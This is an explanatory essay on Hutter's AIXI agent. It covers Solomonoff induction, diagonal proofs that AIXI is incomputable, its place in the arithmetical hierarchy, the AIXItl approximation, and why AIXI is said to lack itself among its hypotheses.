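# AIXI's incomputability and the claim that it assigns zero probability to its own existence

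## What is AIXI, and what is it said to believe about itself?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn any computable environment and chooses, at every step, the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, proposed it in 2000 and proved the main early results about it in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It joins Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, with sequential decision theory, which deals with choices whose consequences play out over many steps. The name combines "AI" with ξ, the Greek letter xi, Hutter's symbol for the probability assignment at the core of the definition.

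No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's introduction to the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives incomputability as the model's major drawback, and in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. Critics have concluded from this that AIXI must assign zero probability to its own existence, and that nothing it observes could change that. What this claim means depends on the details of AIXI's definition.

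### The loop and the hypotheses

Hutter splits the world into an agent and an environment. At each time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations might be camera images, and the rewards might be numbers that a human supervisor types in. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history.

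An environment $\nu$ is a rule for producing percepts in response to the agent's actions. The notation $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ means the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The double bar separates the environment's outputs, on the left, from its inputs, on the right. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

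People call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind and matter, because it interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it needs a set of hypotheses and a starting weight for each. Solomonoff proposed using all computer programs as the hypotheses. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine, $U$, can imitate any other Turing machine given that machine's description, much as one laptop can run any software. For a fixed $U$, every computable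 process has at least one program, a string of bits that makes $U$ produce it.

A program of $\ell$ bits gets the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$. The number comes from coin flips: if $U$ reads random flips in place of a program, the chance that the first $\ell$ flips spell out one particular program is $2^{-\ell}$. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start ahead, though no program starts at zero. For a string $x$, Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is the chance that $U$, reading coin flips, prints something that begins with $x$:

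$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for any continuation. (The sum leaves out programs that merely extend another program already in it, which would count the same flips twice.)

$M$ is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print $x$ and then compute forever without printing another symbol, and their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards any continuation of $x$. If $M(x)$ were 0.5, $M(x0)$ might be 0.3 and $M(x1)$ 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 belonging to programs that print nothing after $x$. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may lose weight in this way, so its total is at most 1 and $\nu(x) \geq \sum_a \nu(xa)$. Rescaling the numbers can remove the gap, but it has a drawback, because no program can determine in general which other programs will never print another symbol (the halting problem).

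Without rescaling, we can still approximate $M(x)$ from below. If we run all programs in parallel for longer and longer, adding $2^{-\ell}$ whenever a new one prints $x$, the total climbs towards $M(x)$. The total never exceeds $M(x)$, but we can't compute how far below it we are at any point. Mathematicians call a function lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below in this way.

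### Mixtures and dominance

$M$ has a second form, equal to the first up to a constant factor, and it is the handier one for proofs. List all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which is possible because each corresponds to a program, and add them up with positive weights:

$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Each $\nu$ is a hypothesis about where the symbols come from, and together these hypotheses form the hypothesis class. $M$ is the universal mixture.

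No term of the sum is negative, so $M(x)$ is at least as large as any single term, which means $M(x) \geq w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every $x$. This property is called dominance ($M$ dominates $\nu$), and most of the theory depends on it. Suppose that a deterministic rule with a $K$-bit description generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Whenever the symbol to which $M$ assigns the higher probability turns out to be wrong, the right symbol had probability at most 1/2, so $M$'s probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never fall below $2^{-K}$, so $M$ can predict the wrong symbol at most $K$ times in the whole infinite sequence.

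Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers random sequences as well: if a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates the symbols, then the squared differences between $M$'s and $\mu$'s probabilities for the next symbol have a finite expected sum over all time,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu \Big[ \sum_a \big( M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \big)^2 \Big] \;\leq\; K(\mu) \ln 2 .$$

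An agent needs hypotheses with a second input, since what it sees depends on what it does. Hutter's $\xi$ therefore sums over programs that read the actions and print the percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

There is again an equivalent mixture, $\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, now over all lower semicomputable environments $\nu$. As before, the mixture dominates each of them, whatever the actions.

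$M$ and $\xi$ look similar, but $M$ assigns a probability to every symbol of a sequence, while $\xi$ assigns probabilities only to percepts. Wyeth and Hutter note that $\xi$, as a function of the whole history, is not even a semimeasure, because the semimeasure inequality fails at the positions of actions. For example, if the action 0 is appended to a history, the value of $\xi$ stays the same because there is no new percept to predict. The same is true if the action 1 is appended instead. The two continuations together therefore have twice the weight of the original history, because $\xi$ does not predict the action and so does not divide the weight between them.

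### The formula

An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps that follows AIXI takes, at time $t$, the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \;\cdots\; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[\, r_t + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)=e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that print exactly the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_m$ when $U$ runs them with the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. Some of those percepts are already in the past, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed something else. AIXI learns only through this exclusion, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes as eliminating programs once they become inconsistent with the history.

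The square bracket contains the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum over $e$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum over $a$ picks the best action given the percepts so far. The plan is therefore a tree with a separate branch for every possible percept, which lets the agent react to what it learns. The leftmost arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

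The formula omits Bayes' rule's division by the probability of the history so far, because that number is the same for every candidate action and cannot affect which action is chosen. Although the programs are deterministic, AIXI can still account for chance. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) points out that the sum over programs is formally equivalent to the mixture over environments, many of which are random. The definition leaves open the choice of $U$ and the rule for breaking ties between equally good actions, so "AIXI" strictly names a family of policies.

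The actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ are inputs to $U$, along with the program $q$. A program doesn't have to output them, and its weight doesn't depend on how well it predicts them. The agent's future choices enter only through the maxima. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action later on and works out which action that is, rather than forming hypotheses about what it will do.

### Three environments

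An example with three hypotheses shows how AIXI works. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, each percept is just a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent looks one step ahead.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Reward after action 0 | Reward after action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays the action | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| B: pays 1 minus the action | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| C: always pays 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |

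The weights add up to 1/2, so each action's expected reward is its weighted total divided by 1/2. Action 1 earns a reward in A and C, which gives (1/4 + 1/8) / (1/2) = 3/4. Action 0 earns a reward in B and C, which gives (1/8 + 1/8) / (1/2) = 1/2, so the agent chooses action 1.

At this moment the agent has acted but seen nothing, and the weights are still 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, because its own action tells it nothing about the environment. It then receives a reward of 0, but A and C both predicted 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of agents of this type, calls a hypothesis falsified when it gave probability zero to the percept the agent received, so A and C are falsified. Only B remains, and B rewards action 0, so the agent plays 0 next. If the reward had been 1, B would have been falsified instead, the weights of A and C would have become 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent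 would have played 1 again.

Looking two steps ahead would not change the first move, but it shows why the maxima are inside the sums. After either first action, the first reward rules out all environments except those that agree on a good second action, so the second reward is certain to be 1. The expected total reward is 7/4 for starting with action 1 and 3/2 for starting with action 0.

An agent with so few hypotheses can also rule them all out. Suppose the real environment always gives a reward of 0. The agent plays 1 and receives 0, which leaves only hypothesis B. It then plays 0, receives 0 again, and has ruled out every hypothesis. Updating by Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. This can't happen if the true environment is in the agent's class of hypotheses, which *AIXIjs* describes as the one strong assumption of the set-up. AIXI's class is large enough that this assumption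 holds for any computable environment.

### The claim

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter argues that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" (his quotation marks) to the AI problem. Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, disagreed. "The Problem with AIXI", a post there, credits AIXI with adding rigour to the debate about general AI and discusses an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, to calling it a solution. The post is the sequel to "Solomonoff Cartesianism" (2014), in which Rob Bensinger stated the claim about AIXI's own existence most bluntly.

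Bensinger argues more broadly that a reasoner of Solomonoff's kind cannot locate its own computations in the physical world, even with unlimited computing power. He makes the claim about existence while considering the objection that AIXI might learn to look after itself, as toddlers do, if it could inspect its own hardware early on in a safe place. He replies that one would first have to specify what it means for AIXI to understand its own processor, and that AIXI's definition makes this difficult. He writes that "AIXI isn't computable, and therefore isn't in its own hypothesis space." No Turing machine can simulate a hypercomputer (an imaginary machine more powerful than any Turing machine) that runs AIXI, so "no amount of evidence can ever convince AIXI that AIXI exists."

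The argument is that AIXI is not computable, while its hypotheses are all programs, so AIXI is not among them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is incomputable for every universal Turing machine, using an environment that simulates the agent and rewards it for deviating from its own policy.

Bensinger's remark about evidence then rests on Bayes' rule, which turns the prior weight of a hypothesis into its weight after a history:

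$$w(\nu \mid \text{history}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}$$

Good predictions can multiply a hypothesis's weight many times over, but a hypothesis outside the class starts at zero, and multiplying zero leaves it at zero. In the toy case, B was on the agent's list, so its weight rose as those of A and C fell. An unlisted fourth environment would have stayed at zero.

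Bensinger wrote about evidence and conviction, while others stated a specific probability. In a later forum thread on how much an agent's choice of prior matters, one participant took the claim as a premise, beginning a question with "I know that the uncomputable AIXI assigns zero probability to its own existence". The participant asked whether a computable version could acknowledge that it exists and, if not, whether it would have trouble avoiding damage, modifying itself or negotiating. The first person to reply linked to research on what they called "the AIXI existence issue".

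Another forum comment extends the argument to a universe whose physics allows incomputable machines, so someone could build AIXI. The commenter argues that AIXI would still look only for computable causes of what it sees, so "Solomonoff inductors can never entertain the possibility of the existence of Solomonoff inductors".

Academic versions of the argument need a stronger premise than AIXI's incomputability, because the class contains every lower semicomputable environment, and some of those, such as $\xi$, are not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore starts from the premise that AIXI is not even lower semicomputable. It adds that if another agent in the environment also runs AIXI, the environment may no longer be lower semicomputable. The true environment then lies outside the class, and theorems that assume it lies inside no longer apply. Wyeth and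 Hutter describe the same mismatch for the agent's own actions. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so if one tries to learn actions and percepts together as a single sequence, the process that generates the sequence is not in the hypothesis class.

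## Why can no computer program carry out AIXI?

AIXI's formula takes a weighted sum over all programs and then selects the action that does best according to that sum. No program can compute the sum. This doesn't rule out a program that chooses the right action, because we can often tell which of two numbers is larger without knowing either exactly. So AIXI's predictions and its actions each need their own proof of incomputability.

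### A sequence that a computable M would get wrong

Suppose that some program could compute $M(x)$ for every string of bits $x$, to any accuracy we like. It could then also compute the probability that the next bit is $b$, which is $M(b \mid x) = M(xb)/M(x)$. (The division causes no trouble, since at least one program prints $x$ and so $M(x)$ is never zero.)

We can use it to write another program that prints an endless sequence $z$. At each step, the new program estimates $M$'s probabilities for 0 and for 1 to within 0.005, and prints a bit whose estimate is at most 0.505. Such a bit always exists, because the true probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one is at most 0.5. The true probability of the printed bit is then at most 0.51. We allow the extra 0.01 because we can never establish from approximations that a number is exactly 1/2.

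Multiplying these probabilities together gives $M(z_{1:n}) \leq 0.51^n$ after $n$ bits. But $z$ comes from a program, so the rule that generates it is one of the hypotheses in $M$, with some weight $w > 0$. That hypothesis gives the sequence probability 1 at every length, and dominance therefore requires

$$w \;\leq\; M(z_{1:n}) \;\leq\; 0.51^n \quad \text{for every } n.$$

This is impossible, because $0.51^n$ shrinks towards zero while $w$ stays fixed. If $w = 2^{-10} \approx 0.00098$, the upper bound is still above $w$ after ten bits, since $0.51^{10} \approx 0.00119$. With the eleventh bit it drops to about 0.00061, which is below $w$ and so gives a contradiction. A more realistic program would be longer, but this only delays the contradiction, which occurs at bit 1,030 for a weight of $2^{-1000}$.

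Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the same argument with a threshold of exactly 1/2, because their definition of a computable function allows exact comparisons with fractions. The technique, called diagonalisation, uses a method that supposedly handles every case to build a case that it gets wrong. The same argument applies if $M$ is rescaled into a proper probability distribution.

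For the real $M$, the sequence $z$ exists as a mathematical object, but no program prints it. A program can approximate $M(x0)$ and $M(x)$ from below, but the probability that the next bit is 0 is the ratio $M(x0)/M(x)$. As both approximations rise, their ratio can rise or fall, so a program can never confirm that a bit's probability is below 0.51.

No program can even approximate these ratios from below. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg. If a program could do it, we could search for a continuation after which $M$ gives 0 a probability above 1/2, print that continuation, print a 1, and start searching again. Each search would succeed, because $M$'s probability for another 0 exceeds 1/2 after a long enough run of 0s, and approximation from below would eventually confirm this. The resulting sequence would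 be computable, so by Solomonoff's convergence theorem $M$'s probability for the correct next bit would have to approach 1. This contradicts the construction, in which the next bit is infinitely often a 1 to which $M$ gave a probability below 1/2.

### An environment that rewards disobedience

*On the Computability of AIXI* shows that no program can always choose AIXI's actions, even though choosing requires only ranking the actions and might not require accurate values of $\xi$. The proof is another diagonal argument, with an environment in place of the sequence.

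Suppose a program $\pi$ computes AIXI's policy. We can then write an environment $\mu$ that runs $\pi$ on the history at every step and compares its output with the agent's action. While the two agree, $\mu$ gives a reward of 0. From the first disagreement onwards, it gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. Since $\pi$ is a program, $\mu$ is one too, so it belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class and has some positive weight $w$.

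Now let $\pi$ itself act in $\mu$. It always takes the action that $\pi$ would take, so its reward is 0 forever. To get a contradiction, we have to show that AIXI would at some point take a different action.

At any step, the agent could take an action other than the one $\pi$ prescribes. Under $\mu$, this would earn a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Because $\mu$ assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, its weight is now $w$ divided by the probability $\xi$ assigns to the history. That weight is at least $w$, since the probability is at most 1. If we scale values so that 1 means the maximum reward forever, deviating is therefore worth at least $w$. Obeying $\pi$ can be the better choice only if other hypotheses give obeying at least that much value.

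But the supply of such hypotheses is limited. The arithmetic is simplest for an agent that looks one step ahead. Let $p_t$ be the probability that $\xi$ gives to $t$ rewards of 0 in a row, given $\pi$'s actions. It starts no higher than 1 and, by dominance, never falls below $w$. Each time the agent obeys, the surviving hypotheses that predict a reward for obeying must have a combined weight of at least $w$. The missing reward then falsifies them, so $p_t$ drops by at least $w$. With $w = 2^{-10}$, this can happen at most 1,023 times. AIXI therefore has to deviate from $\pi$ by the 1,024th choice at the latest, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ is AIXI.

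For an agent that looks further ahead, the paper uses a theorem that AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it follows. The value that $\xi$ gives to obeying therefore approaches its true value in $\mu$, which is 0, whereas

$$V_\xi(\text{deviate}) \;\geq\; w\, \frac{\mu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})} \;\geq\; w .$$

Here $V_\xi$ is the expected future reward under $\xi$, and the subscript $<t$ means everything before step $t$. The theorem holds in this case because $p_t$ can only fall but never falls below $w$, so it must level off. Once it has nearly leveled off, hypotheses that still predict a reward for obeying have almost no probability left.

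The proof works as written when the agent has an infinite future and discounts later rewards, but it needs more care for a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. For one fixed $m$, the optimal policy is a finite table, and some program contains that table. The claim must therefore be that no single program takes $m$ as its input and returns the right policy. The paper adds only that $m$ should be larger than the step $t$ at which AIXI deviates. This is not enough, because $\mu$'s program now has to contain $m$, so its weight $w$ depends on $m$. We can repair the argument by choosing lifetimes that are enormous but easy to describe, such as $m = 2^{2^j}$. If AIXI obeyed to the end, it would use up a total probability of roughly $w \ln m$, which exceeds 1 for large $j$.

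The theorem holds for every universal Turing machine, since changing $U$ only changes the size of $w$. It also holds for every tie-breaking rule, because deviating ends up strictly better than obeying.

It matters that $\mu$ gives no reward for obedience, because Leike constructs universal machines whose weights keep AIXI on any computable policy we choose, provided that the policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. With such a machine, AIXI could behave exactly like an ordinary program for its whole life in an environment that gives high rewards. The theorem therefore allows a program to match AIXI on many histories, but not on all of them.

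### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. Mathematicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts yes-or-no questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" needed to state them in terms of facts that a program can check.

The question of whether a program halts is at the level $\Sigma_1$ because it means "there is a step at which the program stops", with a single "there is". If the answer is yes, we can confirm it by running the program until it stops. The opposite question, whether the program runs forever, is at the level $\Pi_1$, where we can confirm only the answer no. If a question belongs to both levels, we can search for a yes and a no at the same time, and one search must finish. These questions form the level $\Delta_1$, and they are the computable ones.

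The next levels alternate "for every" and "there is". "Does this program halt on every input?" means "for every input there is a step at which it stops", which is a $\Pi_2$ question. Its opposite is a $\Sigma_2$ question, and $\Delta_2$ contains the questions that can be written in either form.

$\Delta_2$ is also the level of limit computability, at which a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer. For the halting problem, we first guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but while it is "no" we can't tell whether it is final. Each further level requires a more powerful oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions from the level below. The guesses for a $\Delta_3$ question, for instance, settle only if we can consult an oracle for the halting problem.

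An ordinary computer therefore cannot approximate anything above $\Delta_2$. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) require any ideal for a perfect agent to be limit computable, because they consider a theoretical answer useless if no ordinary computer can approximate it.

Whether AIXI meets this standard depends partly on how it adds up rewards over an infinite future. Some of AIXI's hypotheses may stop producing percepts, which we can treat as the environment ending. Hutter's 2005 definition computes the value of a plan for $m$ steps and lets $m$ grow without limit, so it counts only rewards in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while the other gives a tiny reward once and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Hutter's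 definition assigns the second action a higher value. The alternative, a recursive definition, counts every reward as it arrives, whether or not the environment ends later.

In the table below, a policy is ε-optimal if its expected reward is always within ε of the best possible, for some fixed ε above zero. A problem is hard for a level if solving it would answer every question at that level, so we could use a $\Sigma_1$-hard policy to solve the halting problem.

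| Object | Upper bound | Lower bound | Universal machines that the lower bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M(x)$ | $\Sigma_1$, lower semicomputable | Not computable | All |
| $M(y \mid x)$ | $\Delta_2$, limit computable | Neither lower nor upper semicomputable | All |
| Optimal policy, finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | Not computable; $\Sigma_1$-hard | All; one specially built |
| Optimal policy, infinite future, recursive definition | $\Delta_3$ | Not computable; $\Sigma_1$-hard | All; one specially built |
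| Optimal policy, infinite future, Hutter's definition | $\Delta_4$ | Not computable; $\Pi_2$-hard | All; one specially built |
| ε-optimal policy, finite lifetime | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard | One specially built |
| ε-optimal policy, infinite future, recursive definition | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard | One specially built |
| ε-optimal policy, infinite future, Hutter's definition | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard | One specially built |

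Hutter's definition adds a level of incomputability because it depends on whether an environment goes on forever, which takes an extra "for every" quantifier to express. The universal mixture $M$ has a similar variant that excludes all programs that stop printing. Leike and Hutter show that this variant is not limit computable for at least one universal machine, although $M$'s predictions are limit computable for every universal machine.

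The theorems in *On the Computability of AIXI* support a narrower claim than its abstract, which states that AIXI is not limit computable. Proving that would require a lower bound above $\Delta_2$, such as $\Pi_2$-hardness. The paper proves such a bound for AIXI only under Hutter's infinite-horizon definition and only for a specially built machine. Under the recursive definition, the upper bound is $\Delta_3$ and the lower bound is $\Sigma_1$-hardness, so these results leave open whether some universal machine has an exactly optimal policy that is limit computable. However, no universal machine has an exactly optimal policy that is computable.

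### How to build a machine that makes AIXI solve the halting problem

The $\Sigma_1$-hardness proof shows why the choice of machine matters. It uses a numbering of all programs and an environment that behaves just like $\xi$ until its observations spell out some number $n$ in a simple code. From then on, action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step if program $n$ halts, and otherwise the environment ends without giving any reward. This environment is lower semicomputable, and therefore belongs to AIXI's class, because we can start with a probability of zero for the rewards after β and raise it if we see program $n$ halt.

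Next, we build a universal machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of 1/8. If program $n$ halts, the new environment contributes 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to β's lead over α. The original mixture can reduce that lead by at most 1/8, so β stays ahead by at least 1/8. If program $n$ never halts, α is ahead by at least 1/8 for the same reason. An agent that always comes within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose β exactly when program $n$ halts. We could solve the halting problem by showing such an agent the code for $n$ and checking whether it chooses β.

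On most machines this environment would have a tiny weight, perhaps $2^{-500}$, and the agent would lose far less than 1/9 by choosing wrongly. Similarly, the adversarial environment $\mu$ gives AIXI a gain of only about $w$ for deviating, so an agent that tolerates losses larger than $w$ can ignore it. The proof for all machines therefore applies to optimal policies but not to ε-optimal ones.

If the agent's lifetime is fixed and finite, the choice of universal machine can remove the problem. Leike shows that for any such lifetime, some universal machine makes every policy optimal, including one that always plays the same action.

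### Ties

According to the table, AIXI's predictions are limit computable, and so are the values it gives to its actions under the recursive definition. Because actions can tie in value, the upper bound for its choice of action is one level higher.

Suppose a program computes better and better estimates of the values of actions 0 and 1, and always names the action with the higher estimate. If the true values are 0.6 and 0.5, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on action 0. If both values are exactly 0.5, the estimates might be 0.48 and 0.49 at one moment and 0.497 and 0.495 at the next, and the program's answer can keep switching forever. Either action would be fine, but a limit computation has to settle on one.

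A rule such as "in a tie, choose action 0" doesn't help, because we would first have to recognise the tie. The statement that action 1 is strictly better is $\Sigma_2$. It means that there is a gap and a time after which the estimate for action 1 always exceeds the estimate for action 0 by at least that gap. Its negation, that action 0 is at least as good, is $\Pi_2$. A policy that breaks ties by a fixed rule depends on both kinds of statement, which puts it in $\Delta_3$.

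Leike shows that detecting a tie between two actions can be as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. In one of his environments, action β gives a reward of 1 forever. Action α gives the same reward if a hidden test is passed and nothing if it is failed. The test is number $i$ with probability $2^{-i-1}$, and we can take test $i$ to be whether program $n$ halts on input $i$. The two actions are then exactly equal if program $n$ halts on every input, and otherwise α is worse. If ties are broken in favour of α, an optimal agent plays α exactly when program $n$ halts on every input. A program that fails only on input 50 lowers α's value by just $2^{-51}$, and since a failure might come at any later input, no fixed accuracy is enough to tell a tie from a near-tie.

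This construction applies to an agent that is optimal for that one environment. The result is hard to extend to AIXI because AIXI's mixture also contains every other environment, and any slight preference among them could break the tie.

If the agent accepts an ε-optimal action, the difficulty disappears. The program can keep its current answer until another action's estimate is higher by more than ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each switch raises the true value by at least ε/4. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the program can switch only finitely many times, and its final answer is within ε of the best. Small losses at many steps could still add up, so ε should shrink, for example by half at each step. Leike notes that ε may fall to zero at any computable rate without affecting limit computability.

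If an agent already knows its environment, and both the environment's probability distribution and the discounting are computable, then an ε-optimal policy is computable and an exactly optimal one is limit computable. AIXI doesn't know its environment, and its upper bounds under the recursive definition are one level higher in each case. Requiring exact optimality rather than ε-optimality also adds a level, whether or not the environment is known.

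### AIXItl

Limit computability is little help to an agent that has to act now. A program can name an action whenever we stop it, but we can't know whether it would eventually have settled on that action. We also can't, in general, compute how long to wait, because a computable waiting time would make the answer itself computable. Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and allows each $t$ units of computing time per step. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes it in detail.

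These programs are policies, not environments, and AIXItl has to find the best one. It can't compute their expected rewards, because these depend on $\xi$. Instead, each candidate outputs a rating with its action. The rating is supposed to be no higher than the expected future reward, according to $\xi$, of leaving that candidate in control. If AIXItl trusted the ratings, it would choose whichever program printed the largest number. It therefore accepts a candidate only if there is a formal proof that its ratings are never too high, after any history. Such a proof can exist even though the exact value can't be computed, because it only has to establish a lower bound.

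The search for proofs happens once, before the agent's first action. AIXItl goes through all strings up to a third limit, $l_P$, and checks whether each is a valid proof, in some fixed formal system, that a particular program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that have such proofs and discards those longer than $l$ bits. Then, at each step of its life, it

1. runs every remaining program on the history so far,
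2. gives a rating of 0 to any program that fails to answer within time $t$, and
3. carries out the action of the program with the highest rating.

A different program may win at each step.

There are about $2^l$ candidate programs and each may run for time $t$, so a step takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. The initial search takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. This is impractical even for small limits. With $l = 100$, enough for about a dozen letters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ candidates, and a computer that could run $10^{18}$ of them per second would need around 40,000 years to choose a single action.

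Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program that stays within the length and time limits and has a proof of at most $l_P$ symbols that it never overrates itself. Here "at least as good" means that after every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that program's. The theorem therefore compares guarantees and does not directly compare the rewards that the agents would go on to collect. If a program performs very well in practice but has no short enough proof, or its ratings are far too low, the theorem does not show that AIXItl would perform as well. The ratings also refer to expected reward under $\xi$, so they depend on the choice of universal machine just as AIXI does. AIXItl needs about $2^l$ times as long per step as it allows its candidates, so it is not one of the programs that it considers.

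## Why is AIXI missing from its own list of hypotheses?

AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which take in actions and return percepts. AIXI itself is a policy, which takes in percepts and returns actions, so strictly speaking it can't be one of its own hypotheses. The complaint that AIXI is missing must be about something an environment could contain or depend on: AIXI's forecasts, its future actions, or another agent that works the same way. "Self-prediction" can mean predicting any of these, and AIXI treats them differently.

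### Its own forecasts

AIXI's forecasts come from $\xi$, which is lower semicomputable and therefore on the list of hypotheses. A computer can sample from $\xi$ by tossing coins to produce a random program, feeding it the agent's actions, and outputting the percepts the program prints.

The class lacks environments that use the forecasts. One example is a casino that looks up $\xi$'s probability for each outcome and always produces the less likely one. No program can run this casino, by the diagonal proof.

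The gap also affects ordinary learning. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, discusses a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Ideally, $M$ would learn the copying rule and ignore the rest. The obvious hypothesis copies at the even positions and uses $M$'s own forecasts at the odd ones. If it had a weight of $2^{-10}$ in the mixture, dominance would allow $M$ to favour the wrong even bit at most ten times. But the hypothesis needs $M$'s forecasts, and Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that $M$ can fail to learn the copying rule. The same proof shows that $M$ does learn such rules after it is rescaled into a proper probability distribution. The rescaled $M$ is no more computable than the original, so the weight that $M$ loses to silent programs must be part of the problem.

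### Its own future actions

AIXI plans its future actions instead of forecasting them. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either take a reward of 0.6 now and nothing later, or open a door. Behind the door are two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI opens the door because its formula uses the higher of the two rewards, which makes the door worth 1. An agent that forecast its own behaviour, and gave itself an even chance of pressing either button, would value the door at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

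AIXI's assumption is correct here, because the same formula will choose the button when the time comes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* interprets the alternating sums and maxima as abstract planning, and a planner who is sure to carry out the plan has no need to predict whether he will. But the assumption is not a belief that evidence could change. $\xi$ assigns no probability to actions, so an action that departed from the plan would not falsify anything. (Joint AIXI, a variant that does predict its actions, runs into the same gap as the forecasts.)

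### A world with another AIXI in it

The third kind of self-prediction causes the most trouble. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and player 2 gets the reverse. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), each player's only percept is its own reward. For player 1, the rules and player 2 together form one environment that takes player 1's choice of heads or tails and returns a reward.

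If player 2 is an ordinary program, this environment is also a program, so AIXI can learn it. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI should approach the best defensive strategy when its opponent also plays a best defensive strategy, and should exploit opponents with limited rationality.

Now let both players be AIXI. Player 1's environment is then no longer in the class. To prove this, suppose it were. AIXI is deterministic once we fix $U$ and a tie-breaking rule, so for each coin player 1 might show, one reward has probability 1. A program that approximates these probabilities from below would eventually show which reward that is, so we could compute the environment. In each round we could then compute player 1's reward for heads, infer player 2's coin, and have player 1 show the same one. Player 2 would lose every time, so we would have a program that lists the actions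 AIXI takes while it receives only zeros. With that list we could build the environment that rewards disobedience, because that environment depends only on AIXI's choices along a run of zeros, and the same contradiction as before would follow. By the same argument with the roles swapped, player 2's environment is not in the class either.

This does not prove that either AIXI plays badly, only that the usual guarantees no longer apply.

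People have the same problem when they try to outguess each other. If two players' strategies were known programs, player 1 might run player 2's program to predict its move, but that program would be running player 1's, and so on without end. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think.

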